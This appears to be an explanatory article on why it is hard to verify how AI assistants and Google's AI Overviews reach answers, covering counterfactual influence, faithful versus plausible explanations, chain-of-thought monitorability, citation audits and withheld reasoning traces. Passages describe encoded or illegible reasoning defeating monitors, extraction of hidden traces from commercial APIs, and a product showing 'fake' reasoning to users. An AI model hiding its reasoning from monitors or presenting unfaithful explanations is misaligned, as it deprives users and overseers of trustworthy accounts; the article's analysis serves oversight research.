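# Opaque reasoning in commercial AI models: why it is hard to verify how a summary or recommendation was reached

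## Four questions about how an answer was reached

Chat assistants such as OpenAI's ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude answer questions in prose, often with links to web pages, as do the summaries Google places above its search results. Many of the models behind these products also write a long working text before they reply, but the companies show users little or none of it. The reasoning is opaque in that an outsider can check whether the answer is correct and open the links, but has no easy way to establish what made the system give that answer.

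### From prompt to answer

A language model is a program that takes in text and computes a probability for each possible next *token*, which is a word or a piece of a word. Training sets the model's *weights*, the numbers that determine these probabilities. Software picks one token, usually with some randomness, appends it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. This repeats until the model produces a token that marks the end. CSET's *The Surprising Power of Next Word Prediction*, an explainer from a research centre at Georgetown University, gives the same outline and notes that the full story is more complex. Because of the randomness, the same question can get different answers, so each possible answer has a probability.

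A *reasoning model* is a language model that its developer has trained to write intermediate text before the final answer. The intermediate text is the *reasoning trace*, also called the chain of thought. Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *A Comprehensive Survey on Trustworthiness in Reasoning with Large Language Models*, put the arrangement in one line:

T, A = M(x, C)

The model M takes a prompt x and a context C and produces a trace T and an answer A. Apart from experimental designs that reason without words, reasoning models have no obvious difference in structure from the chat models that developers build them from. The model generates the trace token by token, like any other text, and each token becomes part of the input for those that follow, which is how the trace can affect the answer. In one common form of training, a simple program checks the final answer and returns a reward,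 usually just for right or wrong. This favours traces that lead to good answers, whether or not they mention everything that influenced the answer.

OpenAI's *Reasoning models* counts the trace as "reasoning tokens", separate from the input and the visible output. Developers can set how much of this text a model writes, on a scale that can run from "none" to "max". Who can read the trace depends on the model. OpenAI has published the weights of its gpt-oss models, and its guide *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* describes two channels, "analysis" for the trace and "final" for the answer. Anyone who runs gpt-oss can read both. According to the same guide, OpenAI will not offer the raw trace for the models on its own servers "for the time being". Companies that withhold the trace, partly so that rivals cannot copy it, often show a *reasoning summary* instead, a shorter text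 that another model usually writes.

*Retrieval* adds material from the web to the model's input. Anthropic's *Web search tool*, a guide for developers, describes a loop in which the model issues a search and Anthropic's servers run it and add the results to the model's input. This can repeat several times before the model writes a final response with citations, so one question from a user may become many searches (query fan-out). What enters the input differs between products. In Amazon's version, according to AWS's *Web Search*, each result consists of a title, an address and a snippet of content. OpenAI's *Web search* lists two further actions for reasoning models, opening a page and searching within it. In newer versions of Anthropic's tool, the model can write code that filters the results, and it then receives only what passes the filter. A system said to have "read" a page may therefore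 have received the whole article or only two sentences of it.

### A recommendation and its possible causes

Suppose a parent asks an assistant which of two child car seats to buy. The assistant recommends Seat A, on the ground that it did better in side-impact crash tests, and cites a consumer magazine's test, a review on a parenting site and the manufacturer's product page.

The obvious cause is the content of a page, perhaps a higher score for Seat A in the magazine. The order of the search results could also matter, if the parenting site's review came first. So could the parent's wording, since "Which is safer?" and "Which is better value?" call for different evidence, and the parent may have named Seat A first. OpenAI's *Shopping with ChatGPT Search* says that product results take account of the question, the assistant's stored memory of earlier conversations and any standing instructions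 from the user, so a remark about a small car made months ago could have changed the choice.

Other causes are hidden from the parent. The *operator*, the company that runs the assistant, can put its own instructions before the user's question in a text called the system prompt. Anthropic tells developers that this text can make the model more likely to search or more likely to answer directly. Developers can also limit searches to certain sites or block others. A shop might instruct its assistant to favour seats in stock.

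Many users would suspect advertising first. OpenAI's *Ads in ChatGPT* states that ads, which may appear on the Free and Go plans, run on separate systems from the chat model and that advertisers cannot shape, rank or alter its responses. This is the company's own assurance, and the parent cannot confirm it from anything on the screen.

Finally, training data can lead a model to favour a product before it searches. According to OpenAI's shopping page, the products shown depend partly on responses that the model generates before it considers new search results. The information behind those responses comes from the public internet, third-party partners, and users, human trainers and researchers, according to OpenAI's *How ChatGPT and our foundation models are developed*. If parents praised Seat A on many forums some years ago, the model may favour it whatever today's pages contain.

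### The four questions

*Is the answer correct?* Crash data can settle whether Seat A protects a child better, without anyone examining the assistant.

*Do the cited pages support it?* A *supported claim* is one that the cited page confirms. The parent can check this by opening the links. A correct answer can still be unsupported. Seat A may well be the safer seat even if the magazine's article covers only front impacts and the other two pages do not mention crash tests.

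*What did the system read?* A cited page can support a claim that the system did not take from it. The manufacturer's page may contain the side-impact result in its last paragraph, while the model received only a snippet about colours and price and produced the crash-test claim from its training. The parent who opens the link finds the result there and reasonably but wrongly concludes that the claim came from the page. The model may also have read pages that the answer does not cite, such as a forum thread. OpenAI tells developers that the list of addresses a model consulted is often longer than the list of citations.

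*Which inputs changed the answer?* A *used source* is one whose removal would have changed the answer. The system may have read all three pages in full but used none of them, because the model's training would have led it to recommend Seat A without them. In another conversation, the uncited forum thread might have determined the recommendation and made it wrong.

The first two questions are about the answer and the pages, and a careful reader can work on them with public material. The other two are about something that happened inside a company's system.

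### Influence as a difference in probability

A definition of influence should not depend on what the model writes about itself. Under the usual counterfactual definition, a factor influences an answer if removing only that factor changes the probability of that answer. In a *counterfactual test*, a tester runs the system again with one input changed to see whether the answer changes. Because answers vary from run to run anyway, the tester needs many runs with the factor and many without it.

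Say that the assistant recommends Seat A in 80 of 100 runs when the magazine's test is among the results, and in 30 of 100 when it is not. The influence of the page is then 0.8 − 0.3 = 0.5. Bürger, Komorowski and colleagues (2026), in *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary*, call this difference the total effect, and they derive a second number from it:

(0.8 − 0.3) / 0.8 = 0.625

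The excess fraction, a term from epidemiology, is the smallest share of the Seat A recommendations that the page must account for. With the page, 80 runs in 100 recommend Seat A. Without it, 30 in 100 still do, for other reasons or by chance. If the page does not make those other routes more common, at least 50 of the 80 recommendations depended on it. The true share may be higher, since the page may also have shaped runs that could have ended in Seat A anyway.

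The parent, however, has only one answer, not a hundred. Bürger and colleagues point out that this kind of test cannot show whether the factor influenced a particular response. It supports only a claim about how the assistant tends to behave with that page present, not about the answer it gave last Tuesday. The size of the effect also matters. An effect of 0.01 may mean only that a factor tipped an already close choice, and Bürger and colleagues count a factor only if its estimated effect exceeds 0.08.

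Removal is also harder than the arithmetic makes it look. To test the effect of a page's position, a tester has to compare two orders of the same results, because a position can't be deleted. If two pages report the same crash test, deleting either one changes nothing, but deleting both changes the answer a great deal. Removing the forum posts from the training data would require training another model.

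### Faithful, plausible and monitorable

A *faithful explanation* names the factors that changed the answer and no others. A *plausible explanation* convinces a reader, whether or not it is faithful. *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems* (Jacovi and Goldberg, 2020) drew this distinction for language software before the present chat assistants existed. It defines faithfulness more broadly, as how accurately an explanation reflects the model's true reasoning process. The advantage of the narrower definition is that a counterfactual test can provide evidence about whether an explanation meets it.

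The assistant's stated reason, the side-impact tests, is plausible. But suppose that deleting every mention of crash tests leaves the probability of Seat A at 0.8, while naming Seat B first in the question lowers it to 0.3. A faithful explanation would then include "you named Seat A first", which no parent would accept as a reason to buy a car seat. *Benchmarking Faithfulness* (2023) quotes a definition by Camburu that distinguishes an accurate description of how a model decided from a sound argument for its answer.

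Jacovi and Goldberg argue that people cannot judge whether an explanation is faithful, because if they understood the model they would not need the explanation. Measuring whether explanations lead users to better decisions does not test faithfulness either. They imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its output is right and random punctuation marks when it is wrong. Users would soon trust the sensible-looking highlights and make better decisions, though the highlights reflect nothing about how the system decided. Jacovi and Goldberg worry most about a judge who sees a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, together with a convincing explanation that is not the real one. They also warn against treating faithfulness as all or nothing. Every explanation simplifies, so it is more useful to ask whether one is faithful enough for a given model, task and kind of input.

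The same questions apply to a reasoning trace. *Does Inference Scaling Improve Reasoning Faithfulness?* (Mehta, 2026) describes the possibility that a model might already "know" the answer and construct a plausible explanation afterwards. The word "faithfulness" can also mislead. Wang and colleagues note that some researchers use it to mean agreement between an output and the text the model received, which is closer to the question about citations than to the question about causes.

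*Monitorability* is how well an observer can predict or detect properties of a model's behaviour from what they can see, such as the trace. The observer, or monitor, may be a person or another model. Bürger and colleagues sort these properties by whether they concern influence (did the order of the seats matter?), process (did the system compare prices?) or outcome (does the answer promote the shop's own brand?).

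A trace can be monitorable without being faithful. If the trace mentions the shop's brand whenever the recommendation is biased towards it, and seldom otherwise, a monitor can detect the bias even though the trace gives crash tests as the reason. In principle, a faithful trace could also be useless to a human reader if it recorded every factor in a private shorthand. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) treats illegible or encoded reasoning as a primary way for monitorability to fail, and distinguishes monitorability from both faithfulness and agreement between the trace and the final answer.

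### Who wants to know, and what they can see

The parent wants to know whether to rely on the recommendation, and sees the answer, the links and perhaps a reasoning summary. The parent could ask again with the seats listed in the other order, but this is a crude counterfactual test, and few people will repeat it often enough to learn much.

The publisher of the parenting site wants to know whether its review shaped the answer, because that affects its traffic and any claim to payment. Its server logs show visits from crawlers, which are programs that fetch pages. Axios' *What OpenAI knows about you* (2024) reported that OpenAI uses one crawler to gather training material and another for ChatGPT's search, so the publisher can tell the purpose of a visit. But the logs do not show which answers later used the page.

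An auditor, such as a university researcher or a consumer group, usually has *black-box access*, meaning they can send inputs and read outputs but cannot see the trace, the weights or the *activations*, which are the numbers a neural network computes internally while it processes text. A paid developer connection gives somewhat more access. OpenAI usually returns the search queries, can return the full list of addresses consulted, and lets a developer block up to 100 sites. The auditor can therefore block the magazine's site and run the car-seat question again, although another page may take its place in the results, so the test may not isolate the effect of removing it. Anthropic returns each result's address and title but encrypts its content, so the auditor can read only the passages the answer cites. In either case, the auditor is testing the developer connection, which may give a different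 answer from the consumer app the parent used, because the app has its own hidden instructions and a memory of past conversations.

A regulator can run the same tests as an auditor. What else it can see depends on what the law lets it demand. Some disclosure duties produce only broad descriptions. OpenAI's *Training Data Summary Pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111* describes datasets of trillions of tokens and lists kinds of sources, including public data, data from partners and synthetic data. These categories are too broad to show whether the training data included praise for Seat A.

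The company that built the model and runs the assistant is in the best position to answer these questions. It can keep the trace, the hidden instructions and every page that entered the input, and it can rerun the question with any of those pages removed. The fourth question requires such reruns, because even a complete log of the input doesn't show how the model would have answered if one item had been missing.

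## Google's AI Overviews and AI Mode

Google has two products that answer questions in prose from material on the web. AI Overviews, which it launched in 2024, are summaries above the ordinary search results. AI Mode is a separate tab for longer questions and follow-ups, which Google opened to everyone in the US in May 2025. Both run on Gemini, Google's family of language models. In *Measuring Google AI Overviews*, Xu, Iqbal and Montgomery (2026) call the overviews arguably the most widely encountered use of generative AI. By Google's count, the overviews reach more than 2 billion people, many of whom may not realise that a machine wrote the answer.

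### From question to summary

When the parent choosing a car seat asks Google which of the two seats is safer, Google's software first decides whether to show an overview at all. According to a company document that Xu and colleagues quote, it shows one when a summary adds something to the ordinary results and Google has "high confidence in the quality of the responses". Google has not disclosed the thresholds or the list of topics for which it withholds overviews. Outsiders can infer the pattern by running many searches. Xu and colleagues got an overview for 64.7% of searches phrased as questions and for 9.5% of the others. The rate for political searches was 7.5%.

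The next step is *query fan-out*. *AI in Search*, Google's May 2025 announcement, says that AI Mode breaks a question into subtopics and issues "a multitude of queries simultaneously on your behalf". For the car seats, one query might ask for crash-test results, another for product recalls and a third for parents' reviews. Fortune (2025) calls these queries "behind-the-scenes searches". Google does not say how many an ordinary question produces. When Gemini 3 arrived in Search in November 2025, Google said only that it could "perform even more searches". *Deep Search*, an AI Mode feature for research reports, uses the same technique on a larger scale. Google says it can issue hundreds of searches and produce a report with citations in minutes. To retrace such a report, a reader would need the text of every search and the results that each one returned.

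The hidden queries can also differ in meaning from the user's question. *Semantic search* matches pages to a query by meaning rather than by shared words. Search software also commonly rewrites the query by correcting spelling, adding related terms or making a vague request specific. If it turns "safer" into "side-impact test score", the model may never receive pages on how easily parents fit each seat correctly, although a badly fitted seat protects a child less. The parent would then get a fluent answer to a slightly different question. An auditor could spot such a change in the queries that OpenAI returns to developers. The researchers who have audited Google collected the overviews, the links and the ordinary results, but not the rewritten queries, so they do not know what Google's software searched for in any one case.

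Google discloses part of how AI Overviews and AI Mode retrieve information. It says that a page must be in its index and eligible to appear in Search with a snippet, according to PPC Land, a marketing news site. PPC Land also notes that Google has not confirmed whether AI Mode draws on the live index or on a separate system called FastSearch. AI Mode can also use a person's past searches and, if the person connects it, their Gmail. Google does not say how much of each page reaches the model.

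A Gemini model then writes the summary. Xu and colleagues, relying on Google's document, describe a custom model that works alongside the ordinary ranking systems and the Knowledge Graph, Google's database of facts about people, places and things. A sentence in an overview may therefore come from a web page, the database or the model's training, and the reader cannot tell which.

Some of the links that come with the summary include a text fragment in their address that makes the browser jump to a particular passage, so an outsider can infer what Google matched to the summary. It is unknown whether the software found that passage before or after the model wrote the matching sentence.

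### Which model answers

On 12 November 2026 Google made Gemini 4 Hydrogen the default model in AI Mode worldwide. Search Engine Journal, a trade publication, reports that Robby Stein, Google's vice president of product for Search, said Hydrogen was also "being used for your hardest questions in AI Overviews". Stein did not say which questions count as hardest or what answers the rest, and Google's post does not mention AI Overviews. Neither Stein nor the post named the model that Hydrogen replaced.

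Google designed Hydrogen for speed and gives subscribers the option of slower models meant for longer reasoning. Argon became available to Google's Pro and Ultra subscribers on 13 October, and Carbon began to reach Ultra subscribers on 10 November, with a daily limit. Google says Carbon "reasons deeply through your hardest problems". Cost is one reason for the division. Search Engine Journal had earlier reported that Google said it ran AI Mode on its Flash models because they are cheaper and respond faster. Two people who ask AI Mode the same question on the same day may therefore get answers from different models.

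Google changes the underlying models often. PPC Land lists Gemini 2.0 at AI Mode's launch, Gemini 2.5 in May 2025, Gemini 3 Flash in December 2025 and Gemini 3.5 Flash in May 2026. For AI Overviews, Engadget's *Gemini 3 is now Google's default model for AI Overviews* reports that a router, software that picks a model for each question, previously sent only the most difficult questions to Gemini 3. Gemini 3 became the default in January 2026.

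Google's announcements are a poor guide to exactly when model changes reach users. Google said that Gemini 3 would be in Search from 18 November 2025, but Search Engine Roundtable's *Gemini 3 Now Powering Google AI Mode For Some Queries, Automatically* (2025) dates the automatic routing in AI Mode to 26 November. On the day Google announced Argon for subscribers, Search Engine Journal's reporter could not yet find it on a Pro account, and Google's help page still listed Gemini 3 Pro as the stronger option.

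An undefined switch can spoil an audit that is already under way. Suppose a researcher finds that cited pages support 89% of claims in overviews before 12 November and 86% afterwards. If Hydrogen answers a share q of the questions, and the old model would have done equally well on all of them, then:

rate after = (1 − q) × 89% + q × Hydrogen's rate

Hydrogen's rate is 59% if q is 10% and 83% if q is 50%. The researcher doesn't know q, so the same result could reflect a serious failure on a few questions or a slight decline on many. The old model may also have done worse on the hard questions.

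Google had also begun a core update, a broad revision of how it ranks pages, on 10 November, so the web results were changing too. Search Engine Journal advises site owners to record both dates. A counterfactual test, in which a tester rewords a question to see whether the wording matters, could also mislead. Google might treat the new wording as "hard" and send it to another model, and the tester could then mistake the effect of the model for an effect of the wording.

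All the audits described below took place before Hydrogen's arrival.

### The Washington University audit

Xu and colleagues at Washington University in St. Louis ran what the university calls the broadest independent audit of AI Overviews so far. Between 13 March and 21 April 2026, they ran 55,393 searches from Google's lists of trending topics in the US. They used a new browser profile for each search so that browsing history could not affect the results. They got 7,583 overviews and saved each one with its links, the first page of ordinary results and the text of the cited pages. The sample is lopsided because it came from trending searches. About half concerned sport and only 278 concerned health.

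A single sentence in an overview can be partly right and partly wrong, so the researchers first had a language model, xAI's Grok 4.1 Fast Reasoning, split the text into single facts. For example, "Seat A weighs nine kilograms and it passed the side-impact test" would become two claims, with "Seat A" replacing "it" in the second. The model also removed headings and repetitions, which left 98,020 checkable claims, about 13 per overview. The researchers then gave the same model each overview's claims and the combined text of all the pages it cited, and the model assigned each claim one of five labels.

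| Label | Meaning | Share of claims |
|---|---|---|
| Clear | A cited page directly states the claim | 84.6% |
| Vague | The cited pages support it only in broader terms | 4.4% |
| Omitted | No cited page supports it | 7.0% |
| Incorrect | A cited page contradicts it | 2.7% |
| Ambiguous | The cited pages conflict with each other | 1.4% |

The first two labels count as support, which leaves 11% of claims unsupported. WashU's summary of the study splits these into 7% that are absent from the cited text and 4% that contradict it, but the 4% includes cases where the sources merely disagree. In one "incorrect" case, an overview stated that the Artemis II mission orbits the Moon, while a cited page explained that the spacecraft would loop around the Moon without entering orbit.

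The cited pages supported every claim in 41.9% of the overviews and no claims in 64 of them. Unsupported claims seem to cluster in certain overviews, because if they were spread at random, an overview with 13 claims would have none only about 22% of the time (0.89^13).

Two people checked samples of the model's work. Of 1,379 extracted claims, 24 were faulty, but the model had missed 273 facts, so roughly one fact in six went unchecked. In a sample of 100 verdicts, 20 for each label, 98 matched the human judgement and the other two were too favourable to the overview.

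The study treats 11% as an upper limit, partly because it did not collect text from Reddit, YouTube, Facebook and similar sites. A claim taken from a video would therefore look unsupported. Of the 9,449 claims labelled omitted or incorrect, 5,658 came from overviews that cited at least one such site. If those sites supported all of these claims, the unsupported share would fall to about 5.3%. That assumption is very generous, because a claim supported by a video may still contradict another cited page.

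The second reason is live information. An overview might give the current temperature correctly from Google's weather data, but the number on the cited page had changed by the time the researchers' crawler reached it hours or days later. Only 48% of claims in the climate category had support, mostly because of weather searches. School closures caused the same problem.

The true rate for these searches is therefore probably below 11%, though the unchecked facts and generous verdicts mean it could be higher. The test was also lenient because a claim passed if any cited page supported it, even if the nearest link led to a different page.

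Xu and colleagues found almost no correlation between the quality of an overview's sources and the share of its claims that those sources supported. A reader therefore can't reliably judge an overview by the reputation of its sources. The sites that the overviews cited did score higher for credibility than the ordinary first-page results, averaging 0.732 against 0.645 on a scale from 0 to 1.

### Correct answers without support

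The New York Times asked Oumi, an AI start-up, to test whether Google's AI Overviews were correct and whether their cited sources supported them. The Star syndicated the newspaper's report as *How accurate are Google’s AI overviews?* (2026). Oumi used SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions with known answers. According to The Decoder's *Google's AI Overviews are correct nine out of ten times, study finds*, Oumi examined 4,326 searches in two rounds, one in October 2025, when Gemini 2 wrote the overviews, and one in February 2026, after Google had switched to Gemini 3.

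Accuracy rose from 85% to 91%. Over the same period, the share of correct answers that the linked pages did not fully support rose from 37% to 56%. Multiplying the figures gives the share of all answers that were both correct and supported:

October: 0.85 × 0.63 = 0.54

February: 0.91 × 0.44 = 0.40

Oumi itself puts the later figure at 39% and calls these overviews "fully trustworthy". Google's answers had become more accurate, but readers could confirm fewer of them from the links. Some answers were wrong even when Google had found the right page. When asked about Yo-Yo Ma and the Classical Music Hall of Fame, Google found the website that lists him as a member but wrote in the overview that there was no record of his induction.

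A Google spokesperson, Ned Adriance, said the study had "serious holes" because SimpleQA contains errors and does not resemble what people search for. The second objection has merit, since OpenAI built SimpleQA from questions that at least one AI model had failed. Both objections apply more to the accuracy figures than to the fall in support, which Oumi measured by comparing overviews with the pages they linked to.

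A more serious weakness is that Oumi used its own model, HallOumi, to judge whether answers were supported, and such models make mistakes. Oumi also gains commercially if people conclude that AI answers need checking, because its account of the test invites readers to build similar models on its platform and offers free credits.

*Does the Citation Matter?* (Agnoli, Barna and colleagues, 2026), a university study, has since used a public version of HallOumi and compared it with human judgement. The team sent Google 3,611 health questions in September 2026 and received overviews for 96.4% of those whose results it could retrieve. HallOumi agreed with human coders on 81 of 100 statements. In 16 of the 19 disagreements, the humans found support where HallOumi had found none. Oumi's figures for unsupported answers may therefore be too high.

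After correcting for this strictness, Agnoli and colleagues estimate that 56.7% of the cited statements they could check were supported by the cited pages (95% confidence interval 45.3% to 68.6%). Of all statements, 20.8% were factual claims without a citation. In one case, a parent asked whether to call a doctor after a child had bumped their head. The overview included advice to keep the child awake, but none of the cited pages contained that advice.

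This is far below the 89% from Washington University, even though health was that study's best category, at 94.8%. The health figure comes from only 74 overviews from trending searches. Agnoli and colleagues used long, realistic medical questions from HealthBench, an OpenAI test set, and suggest that differences in question difficulty and in the checkers explain the gap. The standard of support may matter too, since Xu and colleagues tested short claims against everything the overview cited. A support rate therefore means little unless readers know which questions were used and how support was checked.

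HealthBench can also be used to test correctness, because physicians listed what a good answer to each question should contain or avoid. The overviews earned 54.2% of the available points for accuracy and lost most of the rest by omitting information. Where physicians had named specific false or dangerous claims to avoid, 22.2% of the overviews made at least one. The grader was again a language model, GPT-4.1, which in a sample agreed with physicians slightly more than they agreed with each other.

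Readers can check an AI Overview without an expert by comparing it with the featured snippet, a passage from a web page that Google sometimes shows on the same results page. *Auditing Google's AI Overviews and Featured Snippets* (Hu, Baumann and colleagues, 2025) compared the two for questions about baby care and pregnancy and found them inconsistent in 33% of cases. A parent can't rely on both when they conflict, but the comparison doesn't show which one is wrong.

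### What checking costs the reader

The reader has to notice when an overview is false, although courts may decide who is liable for it. In the Washington University data, fully checking an average overview means opening eight pages to confirm 13 claims. In 2025, Google showed at most three of the sources beside an overview on a computer until the user clicked for more, and on a phone it might show none.

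Few people open the sources that an overview cites. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, studied a month of browsing by 900 US adults who had agreed to let the Pew Research Center monitor them. On pages with an overview, people clicked a cited source in about 1% of visits. They clicked an ordinary result in 8% of those visits, compared with 15% of visits to pages without an overview. They were also more likely to stop browsing after a page with an overview (26%) than after one without (16%).

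The data date from March 2025, and the researchers counted only clicks on the first three cited links. They could not show that the overviews caused the difference, because people may use Google differently for the kinds of questions that trigger an overview.

A later experiment, reported in *Google AI Overviews and Publisher Traffic* (Agarwal and Sen, 2026), deals with that problem. Over 1,000 Chrome users in the US installed a browser extension, which hid every overview for a randomly chosen group and moved the other results up. On searches where Google would have shown an overview, people averaged 0.61 clicks to outside websites when it was hidden and 0.38 when it was visible, a reduction of 38%. The share of searches without any outside click rose from 54% to 72% when overviews were visible. The two groups behaved alike on searches that did not trigger an overview, which supports the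 conclusion that the overviews caused the difference.

The paper is a preliminary draft, and its click counts include visits for any purpose. It shows that overviews lead people to open fewer web pages, but it does not measure how often those people would have used a page to check a claim. Participants whose overviews were hidden were just as satisfied with their searches. Google told Fortune in 2025 that it sends "billions of clicks to the web every day", but that total, even if accurate, does not show how often readers of overviews open the sources.

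### From citations to causes

The cited pages also provide some evidence about the hidden retrieval. In the Washington University audit, 29.8% of the domains cited in overviews did not appear on the first page of results for the same search. Search Engine Journal reports a similar pattern in data from Ahrefs, which sells search-marketing tools. In that data, 37% of cited pages ranked in the top ten ordinary results, and 36% were outside the top 100.

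Xu and colleagues conclude that Google uses a different mechanism to select sources for overviews than to rank ordinary search results. Query fan-out could be part of that mechanism. For example, a crash-test page that ranks low for the parent's question might rank first for a hidden query about side impacts. The first page of results is therefore a poor guide to which sources the model received.

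Kakimov, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Citation Behavior in AI-Generated Search Summaries*, studied citations to pages outside the retrieved results, using searches about subjects such as health and money. They found that overviews cited AI-generated pages more often than human-written ones, even at the same search rank, and that citations to pages outside the retrieved results accounted for most of the difference. But the researchers observed Google from outside, so a page missing from the results they saw may still have been in the results of a hidden query. Their finding also depends on correctly identifying AI-generated pages.

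Agnoli and colleagues come closest to testing whether the cited pages determine the quality of the answers. If they did, overviews with better support from their citations should be more accurate, but in the study's health data the correlation between support and accuracy was 0.01, practically zero. Overviews without citations scored about as well as those with them, earning 40.4% of the points for accuracy and completeness compared with 39.2%.

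They offer three possible explanations. The pages may be outdated or contradict medical consensus, so answers that follow them faithfully score no higher. Gemini may rely mainly on its training, which may have included the same pages. Or the system may write the answer first and then look for matching citations.

The study acknowledges that it cannot distinguish between these explanations and proposes comparing Gemini's answers with and without retrieval. Google could run that comparison, or remove a single source and search again, but the auditors had only the finished page. They could test whether an overview was correct and whether its citations supported it, for particular questions on particular dates. They could only partly guess from the citations what the model had read, and could not establish which of those pages, if any, had changed the answer.

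## Hidden reasoning and its summaries in ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini

The auditors of Google's overviews could see only the finished page. Many chat assistants also display a few lines about what the model is "thinking" while the user waits, but these lines usually come from a summary of the reasoning, not from the reasoning trace itself.

### What the companies return

The companies set out their policies in guides for developers who build products on the models. ChatGPT and the other consumer apps may show something different.

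Anthropic's *Thinking* is the most explicit of these guides. No setting returns the raw trace, and recent models, including Claude Opus 5.5 and Claude Fable 5.2, return no readable reasoning by default. Developers can ask for a summary, which a different model writes. The model that did the reasoning never receives this summary and so can't correct it. Anthropic says the summary preserves the "key ideas" but doesn't explain how the second model picks them. Anthropic may also withhold parts of the reasoning on safety grounds.

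Some Claude models also write progress updates between searches or other actions. Anthropic describes these as notes for the person watching, separate from the reasoning. A developer who asks for summaries of the reasoning receives them in the same format as the updates and cannot tell the two apart. A line such as "Found the crash-test scores, now comparing prices" might therefore be a summary of the model's reasoning or an update written for the customer.

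OpenAI likewise provides only a summary of a model's reasoning, and only on request. For its latest models, the developer's organisation may have to verify its identity first. OpenAI's guide mentions a "summarizer" with several levels of detail, but does not explain what the summaries leave out. The guide's examples use GPT-5.5. Vercel, which gives developers access to models from many companies, documents the same summary option alongside an example for the newer GPT-6 Astra.

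Google's *Gemini thinking* describes a similar arrangement for Gemini models up to 3.5 Flash. Developers get only the final answer unless they turn on summaries, and a summary can still be empty if the model did little reasoning. Google doesn't make clear whether the reasoning model or another model writes the summaries.

All three companies can also return an encrypted block, which the developer sends back with the next message so that the model can continue from its earlier reasoning. Anthropic's block contains the full trace, which only Anthropic's servers can decrypt. A shop that runs its assistant on Claude may therefore store the complete reasoning behind every car-seat recommendation on its own computers without being able to read it.

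| Models | Raw trace | Summary | Encrypted block |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's hosted models | No | On request | On request |
| Recent Claude models | No | On request | With each block of reasoning |
| Gemini | No | On request | With each block of reasoning |
| gpt-oss, DeepSeek R1 | Yes | Unnecessary | Unnecessary |

Anyone who runs the open-weight models in the last row can read their traces. A researcher could have another model summarise such a trace and check what the summary leaves out, but this would test the researcher's own summariser, since OpenAI's and Anthropic's are not available for such tests.

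### What a summary leaves out

A sample in OpenAI's guide shows how a summary can differ from the answer it accompanies. The model is asked for the capital of France. According to the summary, it considers adding a hint of the city's charm, but it answers only "The capital of France is Paris." The model may have dropped the idea later in its trace, or the summariser may have made too much of a passing remark, but the reader has no way to find out which happened.

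Sometimes there is no summary. In *O3 model in API often omits reasoning summary despite reasoning.summary*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one developer estimated that summaries arrived about 25% of the time. Another had added a second language model that wrote "fake" reasoning to display when the summary was missing. Users of that product would have read reasoning written by a model that had never seen the trace. A later commenter called the omissions "known and expected", particularly when the request gave the model access to tools. Web search is a tool, so summaries were more likely to be missing when users might most want to know how the model used its sources. The commenter added that OpenAI had improved summaries for GPT-5 and planned to do the same for o3, an older model.

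*Can LLMs Reason in a Legally Meaningful Manner?* (2026) also reported empty summaries when OpenAI models assessed cases from the European Court of Human Rights. Under three different sets of instructions, the summary was empty in 50%, 20% and 7% of cases. The models still used 1,700 to 3,500 reasoning tokens, compared with 1,000 to 1,300 for the visible output. The researchers considered the summaries too unreliable to score, so they evaluated only the final answers.

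Outsiders can rarely compare a summary with the trace behind it. In August 2026, *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* reported that outside researchers had recovered hidden traces from commercial models. On programming problems, Claude's summaries were about a fifth as long as the traces. The researchers also examined 18 traces from Claude Opus 4.8 and 15 from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, all on mathematics competition problems. A language model flagged possible discrepancies between the summaries and the traces, and the researchers then checked every pair by hand. They found flaws consistent with a weaker model summarising a stronger model's work.

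In 9 of the 18 Opus traces, the model stated the answer before deriving it. It may have remembered the answer from its training, or reached it in a way it did not write down. A summary that gave only the derivation would hide the fact that the answer came first. But the sample was small, with one trace per problem, and competition mathematics may be a poor guide to how well summaries describe a product search.

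Even a summary that describes careful work is weak evidence that the answer is reliable. *Higher Reasoning Effort Improves Reference Verifiability and Changes Reasoning Summaries in GPT-5.5* (2026) compared summaries from GPT-5.5 at low and high reasoning effort. The researchers used a language model to look for recurring features in 862 low-effort and 899 high-effort summaries, and kept 11 features. High-effort summaries focused more on choosing and checking sources, while low-effort ones more often mentioned how to present the answer. References were also easier to verify at high effort, but the researchers found no consistent link between how strongly a summary showed these features and whether the references checked out. Longer high-effort summaries also generally had more of these features, so what a summary mentions may depend partly on its length.

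### How the traces disappeared

OpenAI began withholding raw reasoning traces in September 2024 with o1, its first reasoning model. ChatGPT users saw a summary instead. *Making AI's Thinking More Transparent* (2025), a post from the Social Science Research Council, an American non-profit, reports that developers did not get even a summary, although they paid for every token of reasoning. OpenAI argued at the time that a hidden trace would let it monitor the model's thinking if the trace was faithful and legible. It also wanted to protect its lead over competitors.

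In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1 and showed all users its full reasoning traces. Users liked this, and other companies came under pressure to do the same. TechCrunch's *OpenAI now reveals more of its o3-mini model’s thought process* (2025) reported that on 6 February OpenAI changed ChatGPT to show more of o3-mini's reasoning. OpenAI still didn't release the raw trace.

Anthropic and Google were more open at first. Claude 3.7 Sonnet returned its full reasoning, but the Claude 4 models returned a summary, according to AWS's *Differences in thinking across model versions*. Anthropic said in 2025 that summaries kept the benefits of reasoning "while preventing misuse". Google let developers read the raw thoughts of its early reasoning models on AI Studio, its website for trying out models, until it replaced them with summaries in May 2025. Google said the summaries could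 be valuable for "verifying the model's approach", but developers could not verify the summaries themselves without the raw thoughts.

Claude Opus 4.6 and older models return a summary of their reasoning by default, while most newer ones return an empty field unless the developer asks for more. Anthropic says the empty field lets the answer start to appear sooner. McCanna reports in *The text in Claude Code’s “Extended Thinking” output is not authentic* that he searched the logs of Anthropic's programming tool on his own computer for the model's reasoning and found a 600-character encrypted signature but no text.

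### The case for hiding

A raw trace can help a competitor copy a model. In *distillation*, a developer trains a smaller, cheaper model on a larger model's output, and a trace supplies the intermediate steps as well as the answer. OpenAI has accused DeepSeek of distilling its models to create R1. If that is true, hiding o1's raw traces did not prevent it, perhaps because ordinary answers were useful enough. Withholding traces probably still makes copying harder. Companies also have a reason to keep summaries vague, since a summary detailed enough for an auditor to follow each step could help a competitor too.

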